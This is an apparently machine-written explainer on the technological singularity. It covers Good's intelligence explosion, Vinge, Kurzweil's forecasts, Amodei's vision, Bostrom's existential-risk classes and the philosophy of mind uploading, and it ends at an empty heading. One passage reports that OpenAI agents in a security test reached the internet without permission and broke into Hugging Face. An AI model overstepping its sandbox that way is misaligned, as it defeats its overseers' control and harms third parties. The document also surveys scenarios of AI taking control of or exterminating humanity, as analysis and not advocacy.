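# After the Singularity: Futures in Which People Become More Than Human and Futures in Which Human Value Is Lost

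## What is the singularity, and what would count as a good or bad outcome?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves or each other so fast that people can no longer predict human affairs from the past. Most accounts depend on superintelligence, an artificial mind far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. A chess program on a phone already plays far better than the world champion. A superintelligence would also have that kind of lead in law, engineering, medicine and persuasion.

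People who expect such machines disagree about what would follow. Some hope that people will gain powers once ascribed to gods, such as very long life and vastly greater minds. Others expect extinction, or a world where people live on without most of what made life worth living. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also describes a camp that expects neither. Its members think machines will take over much or even most human work, while economies and states carry on in recognisable form.

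The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early arguments on the subject.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) imagined using a good enough machine to design a better one, and thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Six years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument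 its lasting form. It runs as follows, with one gap filled in at the third step:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer than the people who built it. If they built it at the limit of their skill, a better designer should be able to go past that limit and build a better machine.
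4. The new machine stands in the same position towards its own successor, and so on down the line.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later quotations omit this condition. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

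The steps establish at most that improvement can continue. They leave open how fast it goes and how far, because each new machine may also face a harder design problem than the last one did. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lays out the possibilities with an equation that economists use for growth:

dA/dt = k · A^r

Here A is the capability of AI systems, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly present capability feeds further progress. If r is between 0 and 1, capability grows more slowly than an exponential. If r is 1, it grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If r is above 1, it rises towards infinity as a finite date approaches. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; the usual view is that the equation would fit for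 a while, until some limit took effect.

Ord adds that the pattern of growth depends heavily on the generation time, which is the time each redesign takes. Suppose every redesign brings the same fixed improvement. If each takes a year, capability climbs in a straight line. If the first takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, infinitely many redesigns fit inside two years. No physical process can keep halving its duration forever, so Ord expects any such burst to end when the generation time can get no shorter. Growth can also outrun every exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, so even a very fast explosion need not be a singularity in the mathematical sense.

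Chan, Winter and colleagues think the loop could run in practice (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). The more than twenty authors include the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. They list several obstacles: easy discoveries run out, experiments need scarce chips and data, some tasks may resist automation, and a training run can take three months or more. To assess how much the loss of easy discoveries matters, they cite estimates of the returns to research effort. A value above 1 means that progress would speed up once machines did all the research, and the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But these estimates rest on limited data and simplified models, and the evidence on how much scarce chips would slow progress is mixed.

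Experts are also divided. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, predicted much faster gains within a year or two. Many researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

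### Vinge and the end of the human era

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did much to bring the word "singularity" into use, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized it with dated forecasts. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) credits the mathematician John von Neumann with an earlier use, in a conversation about ever-accelerating technology. Vinge thought the singularity required the arrival of minds greater than human ones, not just accelerating technology, and would have been surprised if such minds arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

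Good had described a machine that would serve as an invention. Vinge replied that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He expected the human era to end shortly after the machine arrived. People might survive, but they would no longer be at the centre of events, and the models they use to predict the future would stop working. Vinge compared the change to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster, and machines could outpace people by a similar margin. Vinge thought most speculation dealt only with "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast. But a dog's mind running at high speed might never reach a single human insight, and a strongly superhuman mind could likewise have insights that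 people might never reach, however fast they thought.

Vinge also described two routes to the singularity. One is artificial intelligence, a separate mind in a machine. The other is intelligence amplification, which strengthens existing human minds through computer networks, close links between brains and machines, and other means. Vinge guessed that amplification would be much easier, since evolution has already solved the hardest design problems, and it would let people take part in the change instead of watching it. Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was also clearly safer, but did not. Amplified individuals could form what one early reader called a sinister elite. Humans have also evolved to treat competition as deadly, and a mind without that ancestry might be more benign.

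Vinge saw no hope of preventing the singularity if it is possible. Each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else developed the technology first. He allowed that the singularity might never come. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware might stop improving well before it could support a mind.

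### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI now does part of the work in Good's loop, though people are still involved. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and that the best systems can complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, compared with a few seconds in 2023. At Anthropic, the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. No system yet builds its successor without people, and superintelligence remains hypothetical, as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes. Laboratories discuss the outcomes partly because their own leaders think it is close. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote in a November post that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams'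 *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Laboratories also discuss the outcomes because of accidents. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Governments have reacted to such incidents and to warnings from scientists and executives. In September, twenty-two national and European leaders and ministers demanded that AI stay under human direction, oversight and control by signing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president. The United States and China did not sign, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

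### Terms for judging an outcome

A posthuman is a being that descended from humans or began as one, and whose capacities greatly exceed those of any present human. A woman who was in good health at nine hundred years old and could absorb the contents of a library in an afternoon would be posthuman. Having glasses or a pacemaker is not enough to make someone posthuman.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people want or what is good for them. These can conflict. When a child wants to eat sweets all evening, a babysitter has to choose between allowing it and insisting on supper and bed, which would be better for the child. An AI system that served a whole society would face the same choice on a larger scale.

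A thing has instrumental value if it matters for what it brings about, and final value if it matters for its own sake. A train ticket to visit an old friend has instrumental value, while the evening you spend together may have final value. Some things have both, such as a job that pays the rent and is also worth doing for its own sake. Something with only instrumental value can be replaced by anything that serves the same purpose. A lift from a neighbour can replace the ticket, but a more entertaining stranger can't replace the friend. An employer who values workers only for their output has no reason on that ground to keep them once machines produce more, but anyone who thinks human lives have final value still has a reason to care what happens to them.

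### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the good its future could have held. The concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, with an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition can apply even if many people are still alive. The first half covers all intelligent life from Earth, so human extinction would not necessarily count as an existential catastrophe if other minds from Earth survived.

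Bostrom named four classes of existential risk after sounds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. For example, a superintelligence asked by its makers to solve a mathematical problem might, without malice, turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

The other classes leave somebody alive, at least for a time. In a crunch, human life goes on but can never develop into anything posthuman. Bostrom's example is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which a stable world government keeps its subjects content and halts development. A shriek is a posthuman world that achieves only a small part of what was possible and desirable. For example, one person might upload their mind by copying their brain's working structure into a computer so that the mind runs there, then repeatedly improve it and stop everyone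 else from following. The future would then reflect one egoist's tastes. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually changes until the things people value have vanished or almost vanished, mainly through evolution under competition. Bostrom thought crunches were much less likely than bangs and gave shrieks a substantial probability.

In 2013, Bostrom reorganized the scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* around technological maturity, when economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. In extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches it. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irreparably deficient way, for instance because machines without conscious experience have replaced people. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with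 good prospects but later ruins them permanently. People can also survive in these last two outcomes.

Both schemes depend on a view about what is good, as Bostrom concedes for shrieks. If a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive now, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world that took eighty years would count as an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would have died first. Bostrom leaves open whether a desirable future has to meet that condition.

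A simpler way to sort the outcomes is to ask whether people or their continuers survive, and whether what they value survives. A continuer is anyone who descends from humans or carries on a human life.

| | What people value survives | What people value disappears |
|---|---|---|
| **People or their continuers survive** | Vinge's best hope: humans become their own successors, and those who stay unaltered receive kind treatment | Survival without value: as in *Brave New World*, people are healthy and content, but deep love, serious art and free inquiry are gone for good |
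| **Neither people nor continuers survive** | Replacement by minds whose lives are good: the last humans die of old age, and artificial minds go on forming friendships, learning and enjoying the world | A superintelligence with a badly chosen goal turns the solar system into a calculating device |

The boundaries between the cells are not sharp. Some people would count an upload as a continuer, and others would call it a copy of someone dead. Value can also survive in part, and there is no limit to how bad the outcomes in the right-hand column can be. Vinge thought that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility. He imagined human-level minds serving as components in larger machines, some so single-mindedly dedicated that they would be put in a mental hospital today.

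Hardly anyone disputes that the top left cell is good and the bottom right one bad, but people disagree about the other two. Someone who values humanity's survival for its own sake may prefer the contented subjects of Huxley's world state to any successor, however happy, while someone who cares that lives go well, whoever lives them, may prefer the happy successors.

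## How do the hopeful visions expect people to become more than human?

Vinge's best hope, that humans become their own successors, is much older than the computer. In 1486, the Italian philosopher Pico della Mirandola wrote that people have no fixed form and can raise themselves to the level of beings "whose life is divine". *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces this hope from Pico to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who thought medicine might lengthen life without any definite limit.

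A century later, the Moscow librarian Nikolai Fedorov turned the wish into a programme. He founded Russian cosmism, a movement that joined Orthodox Christianity to science and space travel. He held that humanity's common task was to abolish death and bring every ancestor back to life, and that people would settle other planets to make room for them. Kurzweil has a similar plan for his father, who died in 1970. He has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, according to a critical book chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wants an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew his father, and to build a program that talks like him.

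The modern name "transhumanism" comes from the biologist Julian Huxley, who used it in 1957 for the belief that the whole human species can transcend itself, with "man remaining man". By then, as Bostrom notes, forced sterilisation and Nazi murder had discredited eugenics. Many optimists no longer trusted central plans for a better humanity and looked to space travel, medicine and computers instead. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec described how a robot surgeon might move a mind from a brain into a computer. The same year, the futurist Max More, who later said "I enjoy being human but I am not content," helped start *Extropy*, a magazine about life extension, AI and other ways to overcome human limits.

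Critics and some admirers describe the goal in religious terms. The critical chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* says these groups hoped technology would bring "civilizational apotheosis" (an apotheosis is the raising of a human to the rank of a god). The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* calls Kurzweil the leading spokesman for "AI messianism". The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who regards Kurzweil as a mentor, co-wrote a book called *We Are As Gods* and promotes it in Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*. The resemblance to religion is a good reason to check the forecasts one at a time, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

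### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil starts from the price of computation. In a March 2025 talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he said that a dollar now buys 75 quadrillion times as much computation as in 1939, after inflation. That is about 56 doublings, or one every eighteen months. The rise continued through wars and slumps, and as hardware changed from electromechanical relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

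Kurzweil then argues more generally that each technical advance should speed up the next, because people use today's tools to build better ones. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. Any single technology follows an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens as the technology nears its limits. Kurzweil expects a new technology to take over each time one levels off, so that the chain of S-curves adds up to one long exponential.

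Kurzweil also expected the doubling time to shrink. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he forecast another billionfold gain per dollar within 25 years, which requires a doubling every ten months. Doubling every eighteen months would produce a gain of about 100,000-fold over the same period.

Kurzweil fits the computing trend into a history of the universe in six epochs:

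1. Atoms and molecules form.
2. Life appears and stores information in DNA.
3. Animals evolve brains.
4. Humans build technology.
5. Human and machine intelligence merge.
6. Intelligence spreads through the universe and reorganises its matter.

The epochs make the merger look like the next step in a process billions of years old, but they add little evidence that it will happen. Kurzweil takes his dates from the computing trend. He expects AI to match the best humans in every field by 2029. In the 2030s, robots the size of molecules would enter the brain through its capillaries and link it to remote computers. By 2045 the merged minds would be a million times more intelligent than ours, which is what he means by the singularity. He doesn't expect Good's explosion to happen in an instant. In 2024 he told Diamandis that growth would be exponential and would only look sudden near the end.

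*The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 book, keeps both main dates. His wider record is mixed:

| Forecast | Year made | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the best human at chess by 2000 | 1990 | Correct (1997) |
| Drones are commonplace in war by 2009 | 1999 | Correct |
| Scanners show all relevant neural activity from inside the brain in the 2020s | 2005 | Far behind schedule |
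| Medicine can return Kurzweil to a biological age of 40 by 2024 | 2009 | Missed |
| AI reaches human level by 2029 | 1999 | Open, and he keeps the date |
| Medicine adds a year of life per year by 2029 | 2024 | Open, but he now gives about 2032 |
| People merge with AI by 2045 | 2005 | Open, and he keeps the date |

Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86% in 2010, though some independent estimates are much lower.

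Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looks more plausible now than when he made it. By his account, most of the several hundred experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 agreed that human-level AI would come but thought it would take a century. AI already does some AI research, and he told BBC Science Focus (*Here's how strange 2050 will be*) that 2029 was starting to look conservative. Some still disagree, and *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) put superhuman AI twenty years away, "like fusion power".

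The forecasts about bodies and brains have held up less well. In early 2024, Kurzweil told an audience that by 2029 medicine would give back a full year of life for each year lived. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reported that his book gave 2030. By March 2025 he was giving roughly 2032, three years later than he had told the audience about a year before.

The size of the promised gain has changed as well. Kurzweil has spoken of a billionfold increase in intelligence by 2045 and, more recently, of a millionfold one. In a January 2026 podcast quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he defined the singularity as everyone becoming at least a thousand times more intelligent, and expected it within ten years. None of these figures comes with a way to measure the gain. Researchers at MIT and the University of Brasilia found in 2022 that exponential increases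 in computing power brought only linear improvements in weather prediction, protein folding, chess and Go, so a mind with a million times the hardware might be much better at such tasks, but not a million times better.

### Biological repair and life extension

The most conservative route keeps the human body and repairs it. Researchers would have to prevent or cure the major diseases, slow ageing, and then improve treatments so quickly that patients' remaining life expectancy rises as they get older. Kurzweil calls this last stage longevity escape velocity.

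Kurzweil says that medical progress already adds about four months a year to the remaining life expectancy of people who look after their health. A woman who expects to live 30 more years would then expect, a year later, to live another 29 years and four months. If progress adds a full year each year, her remaining life expectancy stops shrinking, and if it adds more than that, it grows, though she could still die in an accident.

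The figure of four months is less encouraging than it looks. Life expectancy at birth also rose by about four months a year during the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75 years, but mostly because fewer children died. Preventing those deaths does little to lengthen the life of a sixty-year-old. The longest life on record is still that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at the age of 122.

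Medicine has made large gains against particular diseases. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists several in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which shares its title with the critical chapter on Kurzweil. He reports that deaths from heart disease have fallen by more than half and cancer death rates by about 2% a year for decades. Therapies that reprogram a patient's immune cells have largely cured some types of leukaemia. Some drugs also raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, but no trial has yet shown that a drug can slow human ageing enough to do the same for people.

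The largest gap is the lack of a reliable measure of ageing. Without one, a trial has to run for decades to show whether patients live longer. Amodei wants a biological marker that tracks ageing itself, so that a drug can't improve the reading while leaving the patient as old as before. Kurzweil told an audience in October 2025 that he hopes to avoid the wait by replacing human trials with simulated ones, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. But researchers would still need long-term results from real people to know whether a simulation of long-term effects is right. In July, Gefen (2026) reported in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that scientists were "far from convinced" by Kurzweil's 2032 date.

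### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. To make a healthy person more intelligent, it would have to record from very many neurons, interpret what they are doing, and return useful information in a form the brain can process. It would also have to work safely for years.

The successes so far are medical. When Kurzweil discussed the work of Elon Musk's company Neuralink in October 2024, it had put chips in the brains of two paralysed people. By September 2026 the number had risen to about a dozen, and patients could control a computer by thought alone, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*. C5N's *Aseguran que la fusión entre el cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial* reported that researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health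 went further in 2026, enabling paralysed people to control a digital avatar that speaks and gestures at the same time.

These systems restore abilities that patients have lost, and C5N notes that no existing device can travel through the brain and raise a person's intelligence. Neuralink's first human implant had 1,024 electrodes, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The results with computers and avatars also rely on signals coming out of the brain, whereas Kurzweil's merger needs rich signals going in, so that an answer from a remote computer arrives like one of the person's own thoughts. He acknowledges that looking something up takes five or ten seconds, while a thought just appears.

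Surgery is another obstacle, since few healthy people would let someone drill into their skull just so they could look things up faster. In September 2026, Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian company that is trying to connect brains to computers without surgery (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). A user would inhale charged nanoparticles, which would travel from the nose to the brain, and magnetic coils in a cap would use them to read or stimulate neurons. The headset the company showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. Kurzweil still expects brains to connect directly to remote computers in the 2030s.

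### Uploading

Moravec illustrates uploading with an imaginary robot surgeon. The robot opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans a thin layer of brain and builds a computer simulation of it. The patient checks that the simulation behaves like the original, and the surgeon then removes the layer and moves on to the next. At the end the skull is empty and the mind runs on the computer. A less dramatic method would be to preserve a brain after death, cut it into slices and scan them. Both methods require recording the brain in enough detail, turning the recording into a working model and running it on a powerful enough computer. Doing all this would still leave open whether the result is the same person.

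The computing power needed to simulate a brain may be close or decades away. According to the critical chapter *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil's upper estimate is 10^19 calculations a second, and the fastest supercomputers of 2024 managed about 10^18. If computing power keeps doubling every eighteen months, closing that tenfold gap would take about five years. But according to a 2008 study that Bostrom co-wrote, the true figure could be 10^26, ten million times Kurzweil's upper estimate. Reaching that would take about forty years at the same pace.

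Scanning is further behind. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. The method works only on dead tissue. No scanner can pick out single synapses, the connections between neurons, throughout a living human brain. The best resolution of non-invasive scans barely improved between 2000 and 2024.

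A bigger gap is that nobody knows which details of a brain a copy would need. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but synapses differ in many ways, and a neuron's behaviour depends on its chemistry and on which of its genes are active. The neurobiologist Michael Hendricks suspects that handling the necessary information would take more computing power than society will produce for many decades. Kurzweil replies that consciousness probably stems from how the brain arranges information, so a copy doesn't need every protein, just as a photograph looks the same whether it is stored on a disk or a memory stick. But he also says that finding out how much detail is enough will be a major research project of the next two decades. Amodei thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but expects it to take longer than five to ten years, even with very powerful AI.

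A simpler substitute for uploading may come sooner. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, Kurzweil expects programs trained on a person's messages, photographs and videos to imitate that person convincingly by about 2030. He calls such a copy "You 2", and the program he wants to make of his father would be one. Such a program is not an upload, because it is not made by copying the brain.

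### Merging or abundance

Kurzweil wants people to join with their machines. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave a more defensive reason to merge in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He argued that if two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will come into conflict. A merge would put them on one team, so it is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, people would start up digital intelligence and then fade away on a side branch of evolution. For Altman, merging could mean electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought it had already begun with phones and social media feeds. In June 2025 he still wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

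On 1 May 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) contrasts this with *The Merge* and treats it as an attempt to calm fears about layoffs. The two statements don't directly contradict each other, because a brain implant could be a tool that elevates people. But Altman's argument for merging assumed that superhuman AI would be a rival. If companies can choose to build only tools, they need never create that rival, and the defensive case for merging loses its main premise.

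Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* also makes the defensive argument, suggesting that people may need to merge with machines faster to keep control of the world. But Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that a successful merge would itself end the human species.

In Amodei's vision, people would remain biological and separate from AI, and would benefit from what it discovers. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs in millions of copies, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

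His medical forecast depends on a claim about how biology advances. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of all progress in the field. Small groups of talented people make these discoveries, often years after they first became possible, so he thinks more intelligence could speed them up at least tenfold. That would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five or ten. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. His main forecasts for the five to ten years after such AI arrives are:

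| Area | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections |
| Cancer | Possibly 95% fewer deaths and new cases |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, though existing damage may be hard to reverse |
| Mental illness | Cures for most conditions |
| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years |
| Developing economies | In a "dream scenario", growth of 20% a year |

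Amodei wrote in 2024 that this AI could come as early as 2026, so nobody can judge the forecasts before the early 2030s, but the arithmetic in his economic scenario can be checked now. He says growth of 20% a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa, with about $2,000 per person, up to China's present level in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is about $13,000, so the claim is roughly right for ten years but not for five. Catching up would take longer if the population keeps growing, because the 20% applies to the whole economy, not to income per person.

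People in Amodei's vision would still change a great deal, living twice as long, controlling their weight, appearance and reproduction, and having more frequent moments of joy and insight. He expects some readers to find this tame, but thinks that is an advantage because society can absorb only so much change at once. The two routes carry different risks. Merging depends on interfaces that nobody knows how to build, while abundance depends on solving the alignment problem, so that AI much more capable than people continues to serve them.

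### Would the technology arrive?

Kurzweil supports his law of accelerating returns with lists of milestones, from the first cells to the internet, that come closer and closer together. The critical chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so any such list will have more entries near the present. Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the germ theory of disease, among other milestones that don't fit the curve. He replies that he found the same pattern in milestones from fifteen sources. But the people who compiled those sources were also looking back from the present, so they could easily share the bias.

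The computing trend is better evidence, though it may not last. Silicon transistors are nearing the size of atoms, and the engineer Tsu-Jae King Liu points out that the cost of each transistor has recently gone up. Kurzweil answers that a new technology will take over, as has happened several times in computing, but that pattern might not continue. The top speed of human travel, for example, rose for more than a century through trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets, then stalled after the Apollo 10 astronauts came back from the Moon in 1969. In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional circuits made of carbon nanotubes would succeed silicon, but they have not replaced it.

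Economists at Stanford and MIT have raised a more serious difficulty. They found that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014 only because companies increased their research effort eighteenfold. Across the whole US economy, they estimate that research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep growth per person steady. The number of human researchers can't keep doubling forever, but the number of AI researchers perhaps could, which is why Good's loop matters so much to Kurzweil's case. AI's progress since the economists published in 2020 has strengthened this reply. It works best for chips and software, where experiments are fast, and least well for ageing, where even a brilliant researcher has to wait for people to grow old.

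### Who would benefit?

In *From Machines of Loving Grace*, Glenn Lockwood is alarmed that Amodei's medical vision passes over how much of the world still lacks existing medicine. He argues that AI might then only widen the gap between rich and poor, though he grants that Amodei's essay takes up the problem later. Amodei does say it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. He guesses that, with a great deal of political and charitable effort, perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Some advances would make this easier. For example, a single-dose malaria vaccine is much simpler to deliver than treatment for every new infection. Amodei also worries that people who distrust the technology will refuse it and fall further behind, but he doesn't think it would be right to force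 them.

Kurzweil is less worried because he expects the price of information technology to keep halving every year and to pull down the price of everything else. He cites the smartphone, which almost everyone can now afford. The New Republic finds this too trusting, because Kurzweil calls half a century of growing inequality a misleading perception and says little about wealthy states and individuals who might use the technology to entrench their power. Kurzweil is less sure about jobs. In the January 2026 podcast, he predicted that everyone would be wealthy by today's standards but called it "really unclear" how society would cope without jobs as such.

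The smartphone is a reasonable comparison for a pill or a vaccine, which does a patient as much good in ten years as it does now, but a weaker one for a mind that thinks a thousand times better. The first people to have one could use their lead to buy up companies or write laws while everyone else waited for the price to fall. They could become the sinister elite that one of Vinge's early readers feared, even if the same upgrade later cost no more than a phone.

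## Would enhancement be a gain for the people who undergo it?

Enhancement could leave people worse off even if everyone could afford it. A person might not survive the procedure, even if the resulting being has their memories. They might survive but stop caring about the people and projects they wanted a longer life for. Or they might find that machines do everything better, so nobody needs anything they do.

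These worries hardly apply to small improvements. The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps abilities within or close to the present human range, and rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. A genetic change that let someone run like an Olympic sprinter would be moderate, while an implant that let them run like a cheetah would be radical (Blackford 2021, *Destiny and Desire*).

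Bostrom (2008) argues in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people alive now could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He accepts that other posthuman lives could be wretched, and he leaves aside cost, medical risk and the effects on society.

### Would the person survive?

Uploading raises this question most sharply, because nothing of the original body has to remain. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) asks whether the upload would be conscious and, if so, whether it would be the same person who underwent the procedure.

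To answer the question about consciousness, Chalmers imagines replacing a brain one neuron at a time. A tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns how it responds to its neighbours, and takes its place. Other devices do the same until no neurons are left. If each device behaves exactly as its neuron did, the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before. The patient walks, talks and remembers normally, and says she feels fine. Her conscious experience could have done one of three things:

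- **It vanished suddenly.** Some single replacement then took her from full experience to none. If that replacement was a large one, the surgeon could have split it into ten smaller ones and done them in turn, and could have split those again. In the end, all her experience would hang on one neuron, or on part of one.
- **It faded.** Halfway through, she might see only black and white while sincerely admiring the red of the tulips. She would be badly wrong about her own experience, although her reasoning worked perfectly.
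- **It stayed.** Chalmers finds this by far the most plausible, because the alternatives are so strange.

The argument assumes that a machine can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011) raises a different doubt by comparing the patient to someone with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies the names she has forgotten. Her mind might be shrinking without her noticing, because her performance never drops. The comparison is imperfect, since Alzheimer's damages the abilities a person would use to notice a loss, while the replacements preserve them. But it shows that Chalmers has to assume that someone who thinks normally can't be massively mistaken about whether she is having experiences. Asking the finished upload wouldn't help, because it would insist that it was conscious whether or not it was.

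An upload might be conscious and still not be the person who was scanned. Chalmers imagines a machine that scans a man called Dave without harming him and starts up a digital copy. There are now two conscious beings who remember Dave's childhood, BioDave in the original body and DigiDave on a computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave. If the scan had destroyed Dave's brain, the same thing would have happened inside the computer. So if DigiDave isn't Dave when the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could make him Dave. On this view, destructive uploading kills Dave and leaves a digital twin who wrongly believes he is Dave.

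Gradual replacement suggests the opposite. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with digital parts each month for 100 months. After one month he is surely still Dave. If he remains the same person through each month, then the fully digital man at the end is Dave too, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Anyone who disagrees has to name the month in which Dave died or say that he died by degrees. Surgeons could then shorten the process from years to hours to seconds. At the limit they would replace the whole brain at once, which is the procedure that seemed to kill him.

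The two arguments can't both be right. Chalmers thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose owner replaces the planks one by one is arguably the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is a new one. Stricter pessimists, who think a person is a living brain or body, reject gradual uploading as well. Chalmers answers that our brains replace their matter over the years without killing us, though in that case living cells replace the matter and the brain is still a living one.

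The optimist's best reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) imagines surgeons transplanting each hemisphere of a man's brain into a different body. Both patients wake with his memories and character. He can't be identical to both, because they are two people. But if one successful transplant would have saved him, it would be odd to say that he died because both worked. Parfit concludes that psychological continuity, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. You have this continuity with someone whose memories, intentions and character carry on from yours. Dave could have it with both BioDave and DigiDave.

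Parfit's view makes uploading less frightening, but it also has a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose BioDave learns, a day after the scan, that he will die that night. DigiDave has everything in BioDave's mind except that day's experiences, so on Parfit's view BioDave's death should be little worse for him than forgetting a day, though few people in his place would find this comforting.

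Philosophers disagree about such cases. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 38% leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter, while 31% thought the person would die. Among those who tied identity to psychology, 67% said the person would survive, compared with 12% of those who tied it to biology. In the survey's 2020 edition, more than half said that uploading itself would kill the person, and about a quarter said the person would survive.

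Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before destructive uploading. He would happily choose gradual uploading, because he considers an unbroken stream of consciousness a very strong reason to think the same person continues. But people may not get that choice, since slicing and scanning a preserved brain is widely expected to work sooner than replacing a living one neuron by neuron.

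### Is uploading a sensible bet?

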